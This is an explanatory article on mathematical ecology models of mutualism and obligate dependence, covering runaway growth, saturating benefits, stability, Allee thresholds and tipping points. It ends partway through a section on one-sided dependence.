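# Mutualism, parasitism and obligate dependence in models of interacting populations

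## What does it mean for one population to depend on another?

Mutualism is an interaction in which each of two species raises the other's growth or numbers. In parasitism one species gains and the other loses. Either kind of interaction can leave a species unable to persist without its partner, which ecologists call obligate dependence. *Ecological theory of mutualism* (Hale and Valdovinos, 2021), a review of some ninety years of mathematical models, reports that nearly all species on Earth take part in at least one mutualism. Most of these partnerships involve pollination, seed dispersal, protection from enemies or the exchange of resources. Fungi and bacteria supply up to about three quarters of the phosphorus and nitrogen that plants acquire, and roughly a third of crop production depends on animal pollinators.

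The mathematics of mutualism grew out of work on other interactions. In the 1920s Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra independently wrote down equations for predators and their prey, and in 1935 Gause and Witt reversed the sign of one term in the matching equations for competitors, so that each species helped the other. According to Hale and Valdovinos, the study of mutualism then paused for nearly forty years, and it still gets little room in ecology textbooks. In the basic models of all these interactions, the growth of each population is a sum of terms, one for each factor that raises or lowers it.

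### The growth equation, one term at a time

A population's per-capita growth rate is its births minus its deaths per unit of time, divided by its size. If a population of 200 has 30 births and 10 deaths in a year, its per-capita growth rate is 20/200, or 0.1 per year. A population grows when this rate is positive and shrinks when it is negative.

The intrinsic growth rate, r, is the per-capita growth rate of a small population that has no partner and plenty of room. With r = 0.1 a year, ten individuals become eleven after about a year. If that rate never changed, the population would double roughly every seven years and grow about 22,000-fold in a century, so something has to bring the rate down.

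That something is crowding. LibreTexts' *Density-limited growth*, a chapter of an online biology textbook, uses a patch of black-eyed Susans, plants that shade one another and compete for water and nutrients as they multiply. Each added plant lowers the growth rate of all the others by a small amount. Call that amount self-limitation, s, and the equation becomes:

growth per head = r − s·N

where N is the number of individuals. With r = 0.1 and s = 0.001, a population of 10 grows at 0.09 per head and a population of 50 at 0.05. At 100 the two terms cancel and growth stops. At 150 the rate is −0.05 and the population shrinks. So it settles at 100 from either side, which is simply r divided by s. The textbook's own example has r = 1 and the same self-limitation, and three plants increase to 1,000. (The textbook gives s a minus sign and adds it; subtracting a positive s comes to the same thing.)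 Pierre Verhulst published this "logistic" equation in 1838, and ecologists call the level at which the population settles its carrying capacity. Hale and Valdovinos reserve that term for the level a species reaches without its partner, a useful habit, because a partner shifts the level.

The partner comes in as a third term. Label the two species i and j. For species i:

growth per head of species i = r + B·Nj/(h + Nj) − s·Ni

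Species j has an equation of the same form with the labels swapped, and its r, B, h and s may differ.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| Ni, Nj | numbers of the species and of its partner | – |
| r | per-capita growth rate when the species is rare and has no partner | 0.1 |
| s | drop in per-capita growth for each added member of the same species | 0.001 |
| B | the most that partners can ever add to per-capita growth | 0.15 |
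| h | the partner numbers that give half of B | 100 |

With these values, the benefit is 0 with no partners, 0.075 with 100 and 0.135 with 900. It saturates, approaching 0.15 without ever reaching it. Hale and Valdovinos include this form among their generic models of mutualism, and justify it partly by the time a foraging pollinator needs to handle each flower, however many there are. Older models let the benefit increase linearly, which can make both populations grow without limit.

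Suppose the partner stays at 100 individuals. Species i's per-capita growth rate before crowding is then 0.1 + 0.075 = 0.175, so its population settles at 175 instead of the 100 it would reach alone. The partner's population usually changes in response to species i, however, so we need a diagram to find where the two settle.

### Equilibrium, stability and zero-growth curves

An equilibrium is a state in which nothing changes. It is stable if the populations return to it after a small disturbance and unstable if they move away. *Density-dependent growth*, a chapter of an online ecology text, compares a population to a marble in a wok. The carrying capacity is the bottom of the wok, and the marble rolls back to it after a nudge. Zero is also an equilibrium, since an empty Petri dish stays empty, but it is unstable, like the rim of the wok. A single bacterium landing in the dish is enough to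 start the population growing towards the carrying capacity.

The state of two species can be shown as a point on a plot, with the number of species 1 on the horizontal axis and the number of species 2 on the vertical axis. The point moves as the populations change. The points at which species 1 neither grows nor shrinks form its zero-growth curve, also called a "nullcline" or "isocline". With the values in the table, the curve meets the horizontal axis at 100, the level species 1 reaches alone. It leans to the right as it rises, passing through 175 when there are 100 of species 2 and 200 when there are 200, and steepens towards a vertical line at 250 because the benefit from species 2 has a ceiling. Species 1 increases to the left of the curve and declines to the right, where its numbers are higher than the help from species 2 can sustain.

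If species 2 has the same values, its curve is the mirror image. It meets the vertical axis at 100, rises to the right and flattens out below 250. Species 2 increases below its curve and declines above it. Neither population changes where the two curves cross, which here is at 200 of each species, twice as many as there would be of either alone.

The plot has four equilibria in all:

- Nobody is present (0, 0). This is unstable, since a few arrivals of either species will multiply.
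- Species 1 is alone at 100, or species 2 is alone at 100. Both of these are unstable too. A handful of the missing species would find 100 partners waiting and grow at 0.1 + 0.075 = 0.175 per head.
- Both species are present at 200. This is stable.

The last equilibrium, with 200 of each species, is stable. If 50 individuals of species 1 are removed, the remaining 150 are less crowded but still have 200 partners, so they grow at 0.05 per head. Species 2 now has fewer partners, so it declines at first, at 0.01 per head, then recovers as species 1 does. The general test for stability uses eigenvalues, the rates at which small disturbances grow or fade. An equilibrium is stable if all its eigenvalues are negative (strictly, if their real parts are). At 200 and 200 they are about −0.17 and −0.23. At the equilibrium where species 1 lives alone, they are −0.1 and 0.175, and the positive one is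 the growth rate of species 2 when a few individuals arrive.

Two species can coexist stably whether they help or harm each other. In LibreTexts' *Phase Diagrams*, two weakly helpful species that would reach densities of 1.2 and 0.8 alone settle at a stable equilibrium of about 1.29 and 0.93 together. LibreTexts' *A phase space example* uses the same solo densities but makes the species competitors, and they settle at 0.6 and 0.5. That equilibrium is also stable, though both species are well below the densities they would reach alone.

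### Who gains and who loses

Ecologists classify interactions by the sign of each species' effect on the other. LibreTexts' *A summary of Interactions* lists six pairs of signs: mutualism (+/+), competition (−/−), predation and parasitism (both +/−), commensalism (+/0), amensalism (−/0) and neutralism (0/0), where 0 means a species is unaffected. In the growth equation, a positive B for both species gives mutualism, and setting B to zero for one of them gives commensalism.

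The effect of one species on another can be measured against two different baselines. *Dynamics of Two Species with Density-Dependent Interactions and Application to Mutualism* (Mian, Billiard and colleagues, 2025) measures how a slight increase in one species changes the per-capita growth of the other. One could instead compare a species' numbers with what they would be if the partner were absent. The two tests can disagree. Mian and colleagues mention plants that feed ants in return for protection. With too few ants the plant gets too little protection, and with too many, feeding them can harm the plant more than their protection helps it. At some number in between, the plant may do better than it would with no ants but worse than it would with slightly fewer. Whether those ants are partners or parasites depends on the baseline, so anyone who claims parasitism has to state which one they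 use.

"Benefit" also has a narrow meaning in these models. It means higher numbers or faster growth, not better welfare. LibreTexts' *Dynamics of two Interacting Species* notes that human predators can domesticate their prey, turning them into mutualists. By this definition, a farmed species benefits from people if it has more members than it otherwise would, whatever life is like for each animal.

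### Facultative and obligate partners

How much a species needs an interaction depends on r, its per-capita growth rate when it is rare and its partner is absent, rather than on the sign of the interaction. A species with r above zero is a facultative partner, which gains from the other species but can persist without it. If r is below zero, the species is an obligate partner. Its deaths exceed its births even without crowding, and only the partner's contribution can make up the shortfall.

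If we change r for the species from before from 0.1 to −0.05 and keep everything else the same, it dies out without partners, whatever its starting number. With 100 partners, it gets the same 0.075 added to its growth rate as before. That leaves a net rate of 0.025 when the population is small, and the species settles at 25. The obligate species needs its partners to survive, but it settles at a smaller population than the facultative version, which reached 175 with the same help.

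Hale and Valdovinos credit the ecologists Vandermeer and Boucher with the idea that dependence comes in degrees. Dividing r by s for the obligate species gives a "carrying capacity" of −50, which is impossible as a population size but convenient as a measure of how much help the species needs from its partner. A species with r = −0.01 needs only a little help, while one with r = −0.14 needs nearly everything its partners could provide. If at least one partner is obligate, there can also be a population threshold below which the partnership collapses.

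One species can depend on another without the two being mutualists. A predator that eats only one kind of prey has a negative growth rate r when that prey is absent, so it is as dependent as an obligate mutualist, but the prey would be better off without it. Dependence can also run in only one direction, as when an obligate species has a facultative partner.

The textbook example of mutual obligate dependence is the fig and the fig wasp, whose relationship is perhaps 75 million years old. A fig is a hollow urn lined with flowers, with a single narrow entrance. *Local ecological factors, not interference competition, drive the foundress number* describes how the fig gives off a scent when its female flowers are ready for pollen, and a female wasp pushes her way in, losing her wings and most of her antennae. She lays eggs in some of the flowers and smears pollen from the fig where she was born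 onto others. A few weeks later, the pollinated flowers produce seeds and the flowers with eggs produce new wasps. According to *Ficus (Moraceae) and fig wasps (Hymenoptera: Chalcidoidea) in Taiwan*, no other organism pollinates figs, and the wasps can lay their eggs nowhere else. Without figs, there would be no next generation of wasps. The existing trees would live on for a while without wasps, but no seedlings would replace them, so their population growth rate r would still be negative.

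*Polyembryonic or Apomictic Seeds Enable Fig Trees to Establish New Populations* (2025) reports an exception in one species, *Ficus gasparriniana*, which founded new populations without its wasps through seeds that need no pollination. This single case changes little about the general picture of figs, but it shows that "obligate" is a claim about the alternatives open to a species, and that such a claim can be wrong.

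At the other end are generalist pollinators, insects that benefit from many kinds of flower and need no particular one. *Phenology and pollinating wasp dynamics of Ficus microcarpa L.f.* says that shifts in flowering times should harm generalists less than specialists, because generalists have a wider range of plants to visit. A generalist is facultative with respect to any one plant species, though it would starve if all the flowers disappeared. Its r already reflects the food it gets from the other plants. So r describes a species in a given environment with one named partner removed, and it can change when the environment does.

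### What the equation leaves out

The models that Hale and Valdovinos review mostly assume that populations are closed, with no immigration or emigration, that all individuals of a species are alike, with no differences of age, life stage or genes, and that individuals meet at random. University of Idaho's course notes, *Fish & Wildlife Population Ecology*, list several further assumptions behind the self-limitation term: each added individual lowers growth by the same amount, the effect is immediate, the carrying capacity stays constant and the population is large.

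Figs and wasps violate several of these assumptions. The wasps complete a generation in weeks, while a fig seedling takes years to bear fruit, so a bad season for wasps would affect the number of adult trees only much later. In the equation, the effect is immediate. Wasps from the next valley may recolonize a patch of forest that has lost its own, which a closed model rules out. A population of a dozen can also die out by chance even when its growth rate is positive. The equation can show which outcomes are possible and what they depend on, but predicting dates and numbers for a real population requires a much more detailed model.

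Ecologists devised these tools for plants and animals, but the question of dependence now also arises for artificial intelligence. AI systems run on equipment that people build, power and repair, so in the terms above they look like obligate partners of humanity. That dependence may end if machines learn to do this work themselves.

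## Why does mutual benefit run away in the simplest equations, and what limits it?

In the model that Gause and Witt published in 1935, each additional partner adds as much to growth as the one before. The benefit is a straight line with no ceiling:

growth per head of species i = ri + bi·Nj − si·Ni

The benefit coefficient, b, is the amount that each individual of one species adds to the other species' per-capita growth rate. With b = 0.0005, a hundred partners add 0.05 a year and ten thousand add 5. Two species that help each other this way may level off or grow without limit, depending on how strongly they help each other and how strongly crowding within each species slows its growth.

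### The condition for a stable pair

Take two facultative partners, so that both values of r are positive. At an equilibrium neither population changes, which means:

s1·N1 = r1 + b1·N2 and s2·N2 = r2 + b2·N1

Solving the pair of equations for N1 gives:

N1 = (r1·s2 + b1·r2) / (s1·s2 − b1·b2)

The formula for N2 is the same with the labels swapped. The top of the fraction is always positive, so N1 is a possible population size only if the bottom is positive too:

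b1·b2 < s1·s2

The product of the benefit coefficients, b1·b2, must be smaller than the product of the self-limitation coefficients, s1·s2. The same inequality makes the equilibrium stable. The two eigenvalues add up to −(s1·N1 + s2·N2), which is negative, and multiply to N1·N2·(s1·s2 − b1·b2), which is positive when the inequality holds. Both eigenvalues are real in this model, so they must both be negative.

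Because only the products matter, one species can gain a lot as long as it gives little back. Suppose both species have r = 0.1 and s = 0.001, and species 1 gains 0.002 from each partner while species 2 gains only 0.0003. The benefit to species 1 is twice its self-limitation, yet the populations settle at 750 for species 1 and 325 for species 2.

If the two species are identical, the formula simplifies to N = r/(s − b). Each species alone would reach 100. Together they settle at 200 each when b = 0.0005, at 1,000 when b = 0.0009, and at 10,000 when b = 0.00099. At b = 0.001 the denominator is zero and there is no equilibrium. As long as the two species are equally numerous, the help from partners cancels the crowding, and both grow at 0.1 per head forever. When b = 0.0012, the growth rate per head rises as the populations grow, and two species that start at 10 each reach infinite numbers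 in about 39 years.

The feedback is easier to see if the populations adjust in rounds. Both start at 100, and in each round, each moves to the level that its partner's latest size can sustain.

| Benefit | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| linear, b = 0.0005 | 100 | 150 | 175 | 188 | 194 | 200 |
| linear, b = 0.0009 | 100 | 190 | 271 | 344 | 410 | 1,000 |
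| linear, b = 0.001 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | none |
| linear, b = 0.003 | 100 | 400 | 1,300 | 4,000 | 12,100 | none |
| saturating, B = 0.3, h = 100 | 100 | 250 | 314 | 328 | 330 | 330 |

In the linear rows, each round's gain is the previous gain multiplied by b/s. When b/s is one half, the gains are 50, 25, 12.5 and so on, which add up to 100. Once b/s reaches 1, the gains stop shrinking and their sum has no limit. On a plot of the two populations, the zero-growth curves for these rows are straight lines that tilt towards each other as b increases. At b = s they are parallel and never meet.

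Many ecologists write the model with a carrying capacity, K, in place of s. García-Algarra, Galeano and colleagues (2013), in *Rethinking the logistic approach for population dynamics of mutualistic interactions*, give the theoretical ecologist Robert May's equations in this form, and the runaway appears just as it does above. They also point out a second runaway, which comes purely from the notation. In the carrying-capacity version, growth per head is r·(1 − N/K). If r is −0.1, K is 100 and N is 150, both factors are negative, so a population that ought to be dying out grows at 0.05 per head. This is called Levins' paradox, after the biologist Richard Levins, who noticed it. Keeping r and s as separate terms avoids it.

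### Was the runaway a mistake?

According to Hale and Valdovinos, Gause and Witt remarked that infinite populations are obviously unreasonable, and that experiments in small laboratory ecosystems suggested the interaction should weaken as the populations grow. May took up mutualism in the 1970s, after a long gap in the field, while studying large communities with randomly chosen interactions, which mutualism tended to destabilize. He called the unbounded growth a "silly solution". Quanta Magazine's *How Nature Defies Math in Keeping Ecosystems Stable* (2018) quotes his other phrase, "an orgy of mutual benefaction", and describes simulations in which a pair of mutualists does so well that everything else goes extinct.

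In *The Ecology of Mutualism*, Boucher, James and Keeler (1982) describe the two-species models of the period as partly a reply to the claim that mutualism destabilizes communities and should therefore be rare. Vandermeer and Boucher had argued in 1978 that stability was the wrong test. Stability is about recovery from small disturbances, but biologists mostly want to know whether the species survive, and two species that grow without limit do survive. Boucher and colleagues concluded in 1982 that the usual stability criteria are "probably irrelevant to existence in the real world".

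This is a fair point about survival, but two facultative partners would survive without each other anyway. A model can add only a prediction of their numbers, which the linear model can't give past b = s. (Persistence is more informative for obligate partners, whose thresholds the next section covers.) The argument also assumes that whatever eventually halts the growth will leave both species in place. *Mutualisms*, a chapter of an online ecology primer, takes a middle position, comparing runaway mutualism to exponential growth, a useful idea that something has to moderate before it can describe the long run.

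### Handling time

One limit on mutual benefit is the time each interaction takes. If a bee needs half a minute to deal with each flower after landing, she can't visit more than two a minute, however many flowers there are.

The number she actually visits depends on how long she spends searching. Let a be her search rate, T the handling time per flower, N the number of flowers and v her visits per minute. Handling takes up v·T of each minute and leaves 1 − v·T for searching. While searching she finds a·N flowers a minute, so:

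v = a·N·(1 − v·T)

which rearranges to:

v = a·N / (1 + a·T·N)

With a = 0.02 and T = 0.5, a bee makes one visit a minute in a patch of 100 flowers, half the maximum, and 1.8 in a patch of 900. If each visit adds g to the per-capita growth of the bee population, the benefit at a visit rate of v is g·v, which equals the saturating term B·N/(h + N), with B = g/T and h = 1/(a·T). So how quickly a bee can handle flowers sets the ceiling B, and h is the number of flowers at which she spends half her time handling them.

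Wright built this limit into a model of mutualism in 1989. The linear model is the special case in which handling takes no time, so B and h both become infinitely large while their ratio, B/h, stays the same. That ratio is the benefit one partner provides when partners are scarce.

Now take the identical pair with r = 0.1 and s = 0.001, and let B = 0.3 and h = 100. The first few partners are worth 0.003 each, three times the self-limitation coefficient. A linear benefit of that size runs away, as the fourth row of the table shows. With saturation the populations settle where:

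0.1 + 0.3·N/(100 + N) = 0.001·N

which simplifies to N² − 300·N − 10,000 = 0. The positive solution is about 330. At that point an extra partner adds only 0.00016 to growth, so the feedback that made the linear model explode has almost disappeared. The eigenvalues are about −0.28 and −0.38, and the equilibrium is stable.

Neither species can exceed (r + B)/s at equilibrium, however many partners it has. Here that ceiling is 400. Doubling B to 0.6 raises the ceiling to 700 and the equilibrium to about 616, and the pair is still stable. In the linear model, by contrast, two facultative partners are stable only if they help each other weakly.

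Saturation alone would not stop the growth, however. If s were zero, the growth rate would rise to nearly 0.4 per head and stay there. The saturating term keeps the benefit from outgrowing the effect of crowding, but crowding still stops the populations from growing. Hale and Valdovinos observe that most models of this type include a self-limitation term without any discussion of it.

### Limits on the side of the recipient

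Handling time affects the plants differently. Plants benefit from visits, but a fixed number of bees can make only so many, so each plant gets a smaller share as the plants multiply.

Whittaker proposed in 1975 that the benefit to a host should level off as the host becomes more numerous, because of other limits in its environment. Soberón and Martínez del Río gave a specific mechanism in 1981 with a pollination model in which the plants' benefit depends on how often pollinators visit them. A simple version of the benefit is B·Nj/(h + Ni), where the denominator now contains the recipient's number, Ni. With B = 0.3 and h = 100 again, 100 pollinators add 0.27 to the growth rate of 10 plants, 0.15 to that of 100 plants and 0.03 to that of 900.

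In this version, the benefit to a small plant population grows without limit as pollinators increase. A thousand pollinators would add 1.5 to the growth rate of 100 plants. But the plants would then increase, and the benefit to each would fall. Two identical species that both gain in this way again settle at 330, because the two forms of the benefit are the same when Ni and Nj are equal.

A benefit can also stop growing because partners have nothing left to pollinate or protect. Pollinators can fertilize only as many ovules as the flowers contain, and ants can protect only the plants that are there. Hale and Valdovinos expect both kinds of limit to apply when partners are in finite supply and so are the flowers, seeds or individuals that need protection. They add that ecologists largely abandoned Soberón and Martínez del Río's approach at the time and have revived it only recently.

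### Crowding that gets worse faster

Assuming that self-limitation is linear is as much of a simplification as assuming that benefit is linear. In the standard equation, the hundredth plant in a meadow lowers growth by as much as the second. For many plants, it is more natural to assume that a few neighbours have little effect, while each plant added to a dense stand lowers growth a lot.

Moore and colleagues kept the linear benefit and let self-limitation accelerate instead. Hale and Valdovinos report that this is enough to stabilize a pair of mutualists, even if only one of the two species has accelerating self-limitation. To see why, replace s·N by a term in N², scaled so that each species alone still reaches 100:

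growth per head = 0.1 + 0.003·Nj − 0.00001·Ni²

The benefit coefficient is the one that ran away before. When the two species are equally numerous, the benefit increases in proportion to N and the crowding in proportion to N², so the crowding always wins in the end. Setting the growth rate to zero gives the same quadratic equation as before, and the pair settles at 330 for the third time. (This is a coincidence of the constants, but a handy one.)

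Self-limitation that rises more slowly as a population grows has the opposite effect. If crowding increases with the square root of N, again with 100 as the level each species reaches alone, a benefit of 0.0002 per partner gives a stable equilibrium at about 191 and an unstable one at about 1,309. If both species start above the unstable equilibrium, they grow without limit. A benefit of 0.0003 leaves no equilibrium, although the same coefficient is harmless with ordinary self-limitation. Hale and Valdovinos associate the decelerating form with fast-breeding species and the accelerating form with long-lived or sedentary ones such as flowering plants. Runaway growth therefore depends on both benefit and crowding, but the early critics of the linear model blamed only the benefit.

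### Partners that change the crowding itself

In the models above, the partner adds to growth but doesn't change the crowding term. Some real partners reduce crowding or its effects. For example, one species may provide living space for another, and animals that carry seeds away from the parent tree help them escape the seed-eaters and other enemies that gather where seeds are dense, a pattern known as the Janzen–Connell effect.

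The simplest way to represent this is to let each partner reduce the self-limitation coefficient by a small amount, c:

growth per head of species i = r − (s − c·Nj)·Ni

With r = 0.1 and s = 0.001 as usual, suppose each individual partner removes 0.2% of the crowding, so that c = 0.000002. Two identical species then have a stable equilibrium at about 138 each, compared with 100 without the partner, and an unstable one at about 362. If both populations exceed 362, each relieves the other's crowding faster than it adds to its own, and they grow without limit. Beyond 500 partners, the crowding term changes sign and a species benefits from its own numbers. With c = 0.000003, there is no equilibrium, and both populations grow without limit from any starting size.

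A ceiling on the partner's effect prevents runaway growth only if it leaves some self-limitation in place. Suppose partners can remove at most 0.0009 of the self-limitation of 0.001. Then 0.0001 always remains, and neither species can settle above 1,000. If they can remove up to 0.0011, they can eliminate the self-limitation before reaching the ceiling, so the pair needs another limit that partners can't lift. Hale and Valdovinos suggest the number of seeds that can germinate after dispersal, or the number of ovules available for pollination.

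They also trace decades of confusion to this case. Ecologists have used "intraspecific density dependence" to mean ordinary self-limitation, benefits that shrink as the recipient population grows, and partners that relieve crowding. The first two limit population growth, but the third can let it continue without bound, so the claim that density dependence stabilizes mutualism may be true or false depending on which meaning the writer intends.

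García-Algarra and colleagues instead assume that a partner raises the growth rate and strengthens the crowding in proportion. Rearranging their equation gives a benefit from each partner of b·(1 − Ni/M), where Ni is the recipient's population and M is a maximum population size. The benefit fades as Ni approaches M, so even very strong mutualism cannot raise the population above M. With b = 0.003 and M = 400, the pair from the earlier examples settles at about 310. The model behaves much like Wright's, and its appeal is mostly that it is easier to solve. It assumes the proportionality between benefit and crowding, whereas Wright's ceiling follows from how a forager spends her time.

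### What holds across the families of models

Hale and Valdovinos sorted the models in their review into families: linear benefits, benefits that saturate with the recipient's numbers or the partner's, models with explicit costs, and models in which one species consumes a resource that the other supplies. Once benefits saturate, two facultative partners always coexist stably at higher numbers than either would reach alone, however strong the interaction. Only one of the two species' benefits needs to saturate for this to happen. Models with an obligate partner add a threshold, and models with costs can add oscillations or a shift to exploitation, which later sections cover.

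By some measures, mutualism is more stable than competition or predation. Hale and Valdovinos cite earlier work, by Addicott and by Wolin and Lawlor, on how long populations take to return to equilibrium after a disturbance. Wolin and Lawlor found the quickest returns where the benefit comes mainly when the recipient is rare. This fits the examples above, since help for a rare species speeds its recovery, while help for a crowded one pushes its numbers further up.

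Reviewers of an early version of the paper thought this agreement between models showed that the subject was exhausted, and one comment was that the dynamics of mutualism were "not very interesting" for a broad audience. Hale and Valdovinos reply that ecologists have repeatedly forgotten and rediscovered the theory, and that it must be stated clearly before anyone can build on it. That seems right, but the models of the past ninety years are not independent evidence, because nearly all of them combine self-limitation with a benefit that levels off, and the algebra above shows that this combination is more or less what stability consists of. Their agreement means that the biological details of how the benefit levels off don't matter much, but it can't show that the populations in a particular forest obey the assumptions.

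The field evidence for mutual benefit is thin. In 1982, Boucher and colleagues wrote that few studies had demonstrated an increase in fitness or population growth for both species in a supposed mutualism. Four decades later, Hale and Valdovinos report that most studies still measure benefits to individuals, often through a single proxy such as seed production, and that these benefits may not carry over to the population. They cite a study by Ford and colleagues (2015) in which ants increased the fruit production of their host plants but not the growth of the plant population. In the growth equation, B was close to zero, even though the ants appeared to benefit individual plants.

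### Results that need no particular formula

Mian and colleagues asked how much can be proved without choosing a formula at all. They assume only that the growth per head of each species is some continuous function of the two populations, and that the zero-growth curves are well behaved:

- Each species has a single unbroken curve, apart from the axes of the plot.
- The species grows on one side of its curve and declines on the other.
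- No more than two curves, counting the axes, meet at any point.
- Curves that meet also cross, so they never just touch or run along each other.

The benefit could follow a smooth saturating curve or a straight line that suddenly goes flat. The interaction could even be competition or predation. Most of the models Hale and Valdovinos reviewed satisfy these conditions.

The main theorem of Mian and colleagues is that equilibria with indices of +1 and −1 alternate along each zero-growth curve. The index describes how the arrow showing where the populations are heading turns as you move clockwise around a small circle enclosing the equilibrium. If the arrow also makes one clockwise turn, the index is +1, and the equilibrium may be stable or unstable. If it makes one counterclockwise turn, the index is −1 and the equilibrium is a saddle, which populations approach from some directions and leave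 in others. The indices alternate because the zero-growth curves swap sides whenever they cross, so the regions of growth and decline around one crossing are in the reverse order around the next.

So two stable states can't be neighbours on a curve, because there has to be a saddle between them. The saddle usually marks the boundary between two outcomes. The examples with more than one equilibrium fit this pattern. The species that relieve each other's crowding have a stable equilibrium at 138 and a saddle at 362, beyond which they run away. The theorem also covers equilibria with only one species present, but not the empty state. In the strongly linear model, each of these single-species equilibria is a saddle, and adding a few individuals of the other species is enough to start the runaway.

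If each species limits itself at every density, the sum of the two eigenvalues is negative, so an equilibrium with index +1 must be stable. Every state of coexistence is therefore either stable or a saddle. The growth equation with constant s meets this condition for all values of B and h.

Mian and colleagues also looked for cycles, in which the populations rise and fall for ever. They prove that no cycle can arise around an equilibrium within a region where each species helps the other and the signs of all the effects stay fixed. To see roughly why, suppose the two populations did cycle within such a region. When species 1 peaks, its growth rate is zero, so only a change in species 2 can make it decline. Since species 2 helps species 1, species 2 must be decreasing. Now both are decreasing, and neither can recover unless the other is already increasing, so they never get back to where they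 started. A predator and its prey can cycle because predators harm prey, so the prey can recover while the predator is declining.

A separate result shows that two species cannot cycle permanently if each limits its own growth at all densities, whatever effect they have on each other. The growth equation used here meets that condition, so its populations can grow without limit if the benefit is linear, but they cannot keep cycling.

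This seems to conflict with the 1982 review, in which Boucher and colleagues wrote that stable mutualisms in Lotka–Volterra models tend to oscillate out of phase. But the theorems apply to populations that change continuously. Hale and Valdovinos note that much simpler models can oscillate if time advances in steps, as in models of species that breed once a year, because a population can overshoot before crowding takes effect.

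Mian and colleagues produce lasting cycles in a model by letting the interaction turn from helpful to harmful at some densities and letting one species benefit from its own numbers while it is rare. They know of no documented case of mutualism driving sustained population cycles in nature. However, few long surveys count both partners precisely, so such cycles could exist unrecorded.

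## When does the decline of one partner bring down both?

If two species are both obligate partners, neither can grow unless the other is already fairly common. Small populations of both die out, even in places where large populations would persist.

Take two identical species with r = −0.1. It is easier to write this as −m, where m = 0.1 is the shortfall that partners have to make up. Keep s = 0.001 and h = 100, and let B = 0.5. When the two species are equally numerous, each has:

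growth per head = −0.1 + 0.5·N/(100 + N) − 0.001·N

With 10 of each, the growth rate is −0.065, so both populations shrink. The rate reaches zero at about 38 of each, peaks at 0.053 at 124, and returns to zero at about 262, where crowding cancels the benefit. Above 262, both populations decline.

The pair therefore has two stable states, one with 262 of each species and one with none. The equilibrium near 38 is a saddle and marks the threshold between them. Extinction was unstable for the facultative pair in the first section because a few arrivals could multiply. Here a few arrivals find almost no partners, so their numbers decline by about 10% a year until they die out.

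Ecologists call lower growth at low density an Allee effect, after W. C. Allee, who suggested in the 1930s that animals may benefit from having others of their kind around. Kuperman and Abramson (2021), in *Allee effect in models of interacting species*, call the effect strong if it creates a critical population size below which the population can't persist, and weak if it only slows growth. The obligate pair has a strong Allee effect, although neither species benefits directly from its own numbers. More of species 1 means more of species 2, which means more help for species 1.

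The threshold exists with or without saturation. Vandermeer and Boucher found one in the linear model in 1978. With a linear benefit of 0.003 per partner, the pair above has a threshold at 50, above which both populations grow without limit. With saturation, they reach a stable state instead, but the threshold remains. Hale and Valdovinos report that nearly all models with stable coexistence at high density also have a threshold at low density when at least one partner is obligate. They think this may be characteristic of mutualism. When predators become scarce, their prey can recover, whereas the loss of a mutualist makes its partner scarcer too.

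### The critical benefit

To find the equilibria for any values, set the growth rate to zero and multiply through by (h + N):

s·N² − (B − m − s·h)·N + m·h = 0

This quadratic has two positive solutions if B is large enough, the larger one stable and the smaller one the threshold. Their product is always m·h/s, which is 10,000 here, so anything that lowers the stable level also raises the threshold. They meet when the two solutions are equal, which requires:

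(B − m − s·h)² = 4·m·s·h

Taking the square root and rearranging gives the critical benefit:

B = m + s·h + 2·√(m·s·h) = (√m + √(s·h))²

With m = 0.1 and s·h = 0.1, the critical benefit is 0.4, and the two equilibria meet at √(m·h/s) = 100.

| B | Stable level | Threshold | Years for a small disturbance to fade to about a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 373 | 27 | 4 |
| 0.50 | 262 | 38 | 6 |
| 0.45 | 200 | 50 | 10 |
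| 0.42 | 156 | 64 | 18 |
| 0.41 | 137 | 73 | 27 |
| 0.40 | 100 | 100 | – |
| 0.39 | none | none | – |

As B falls slowly from 0.5 to 0.4, the populations decline from 262 to 100. Below 0.4, the stable state they had been following no longer exists, and they fall to zero. This is a fold (or saddle-node) bifurcation, the simplest kind of tipping point, in which a small change in conditions removes the state the system was in.

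A benefit of 0.39 is not enough to cover a shortfall of 0.1 because B is what a species would gain from an unlimited number of partners. With 100 partners it gets only half of that, 0.195, and by then its own crowding reduces its growth by another 0.1. The term s·h in the formula is this reduction from crowding when a species is just numerous enough to give its partner half of B. If partners are effective at low numbers, h is small and the critical benefit is not far above m.

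García-Algarra and colleagues give an example of this kind for Wright's model, with r = −0.1 and s = 0.001. They needed considerable effort to find values that produced two stable states and a saddle, and took this as a sign that such cases occupy a very limited range of the model. In the terms used here, their example has h of about 15 and B = 0.2, just above the critical benefit of 0.193 given by the formula, with a stable level of 59 and a threshold of 26. Any value of B above 0.193 would have worked, so the range is wider than they thought.

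### Why a small repair does not bring the pair back

Suppose B falls to 0.39 and then returns to 0.41. The pair again has a stable state, at 137 of each species, but also a threshold at 73, below which both decline. They recover if 80 of each remain, but if only 60 remain they keep declining, even though B is now higher than when the collapse began. Recovery from 60 of each would require B to exceed 0.427, from 20 it would require 0.72, and from 10 it would require 1.21. Once both species are gone, no value of B can bring them back, because there are no partners left to provide a benefit. Someone has to reintroduce both species in numbers above the threshold.

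There may be a lot of time to act. Kuperman and Abramson point out that even after the two equilibria collide and vanish, the decline is slowest near the size where they met. At B = 0.39, populations of 100 shrink by only half a percent a year. They take about 136 years to fall from 150 to 50, and another 63 to fall from 50 to a single individual of each species. For most of that time, both populations would look nearly stable to anyone counting them.

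A system shows hysteresis when its state depends on its history. *Mutualistic cross-feeding in microbial systems generates bistability via an Allee effect* (Vet, Gelens and Gonze, 2020) simulates this in two microbes that each need a nutrient the other produces. The microbes live in a chemostat, a stirred vessel with fresh medium flowing in and culture flowing out at the same rate. A faster flow, or higher dilution rate, removes more cells, so it acts like a higher death rate. As the dilution rate rose in steps of 0.08, both species persisted at 0.16 but washed out at 0.24. When the rate returned to 0.16 they kept declining, and they recovered only at 0.08.

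A collapsed obligate pair can't recover, but these microbes did because the medium flowing into the simulated vessel carried a little of both exchanged nutrients. Based on the growth formula and values that Vet and colleagues used, a very rare species would grow at about 0.12 or 0.10 on this supply alone, which is enough to outpace a dilution rate of 0.08 but not 0.16. The pair was therefore obligate at the higher dilution rates and facultative at the lowest. (A later section covers substitutes for a partner's service.) Vet and colleagues also found that an Allee effect occurs only if the microbes produce more of the exchanged nutrients than they consume.

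### When only one species depends on the other

Now let species i be obligate and its partner j facultative. When species i is rare, it has almost no crowding and grows if the benefit exceeds the shortfall:

B·Nj/(h + Nj) > m

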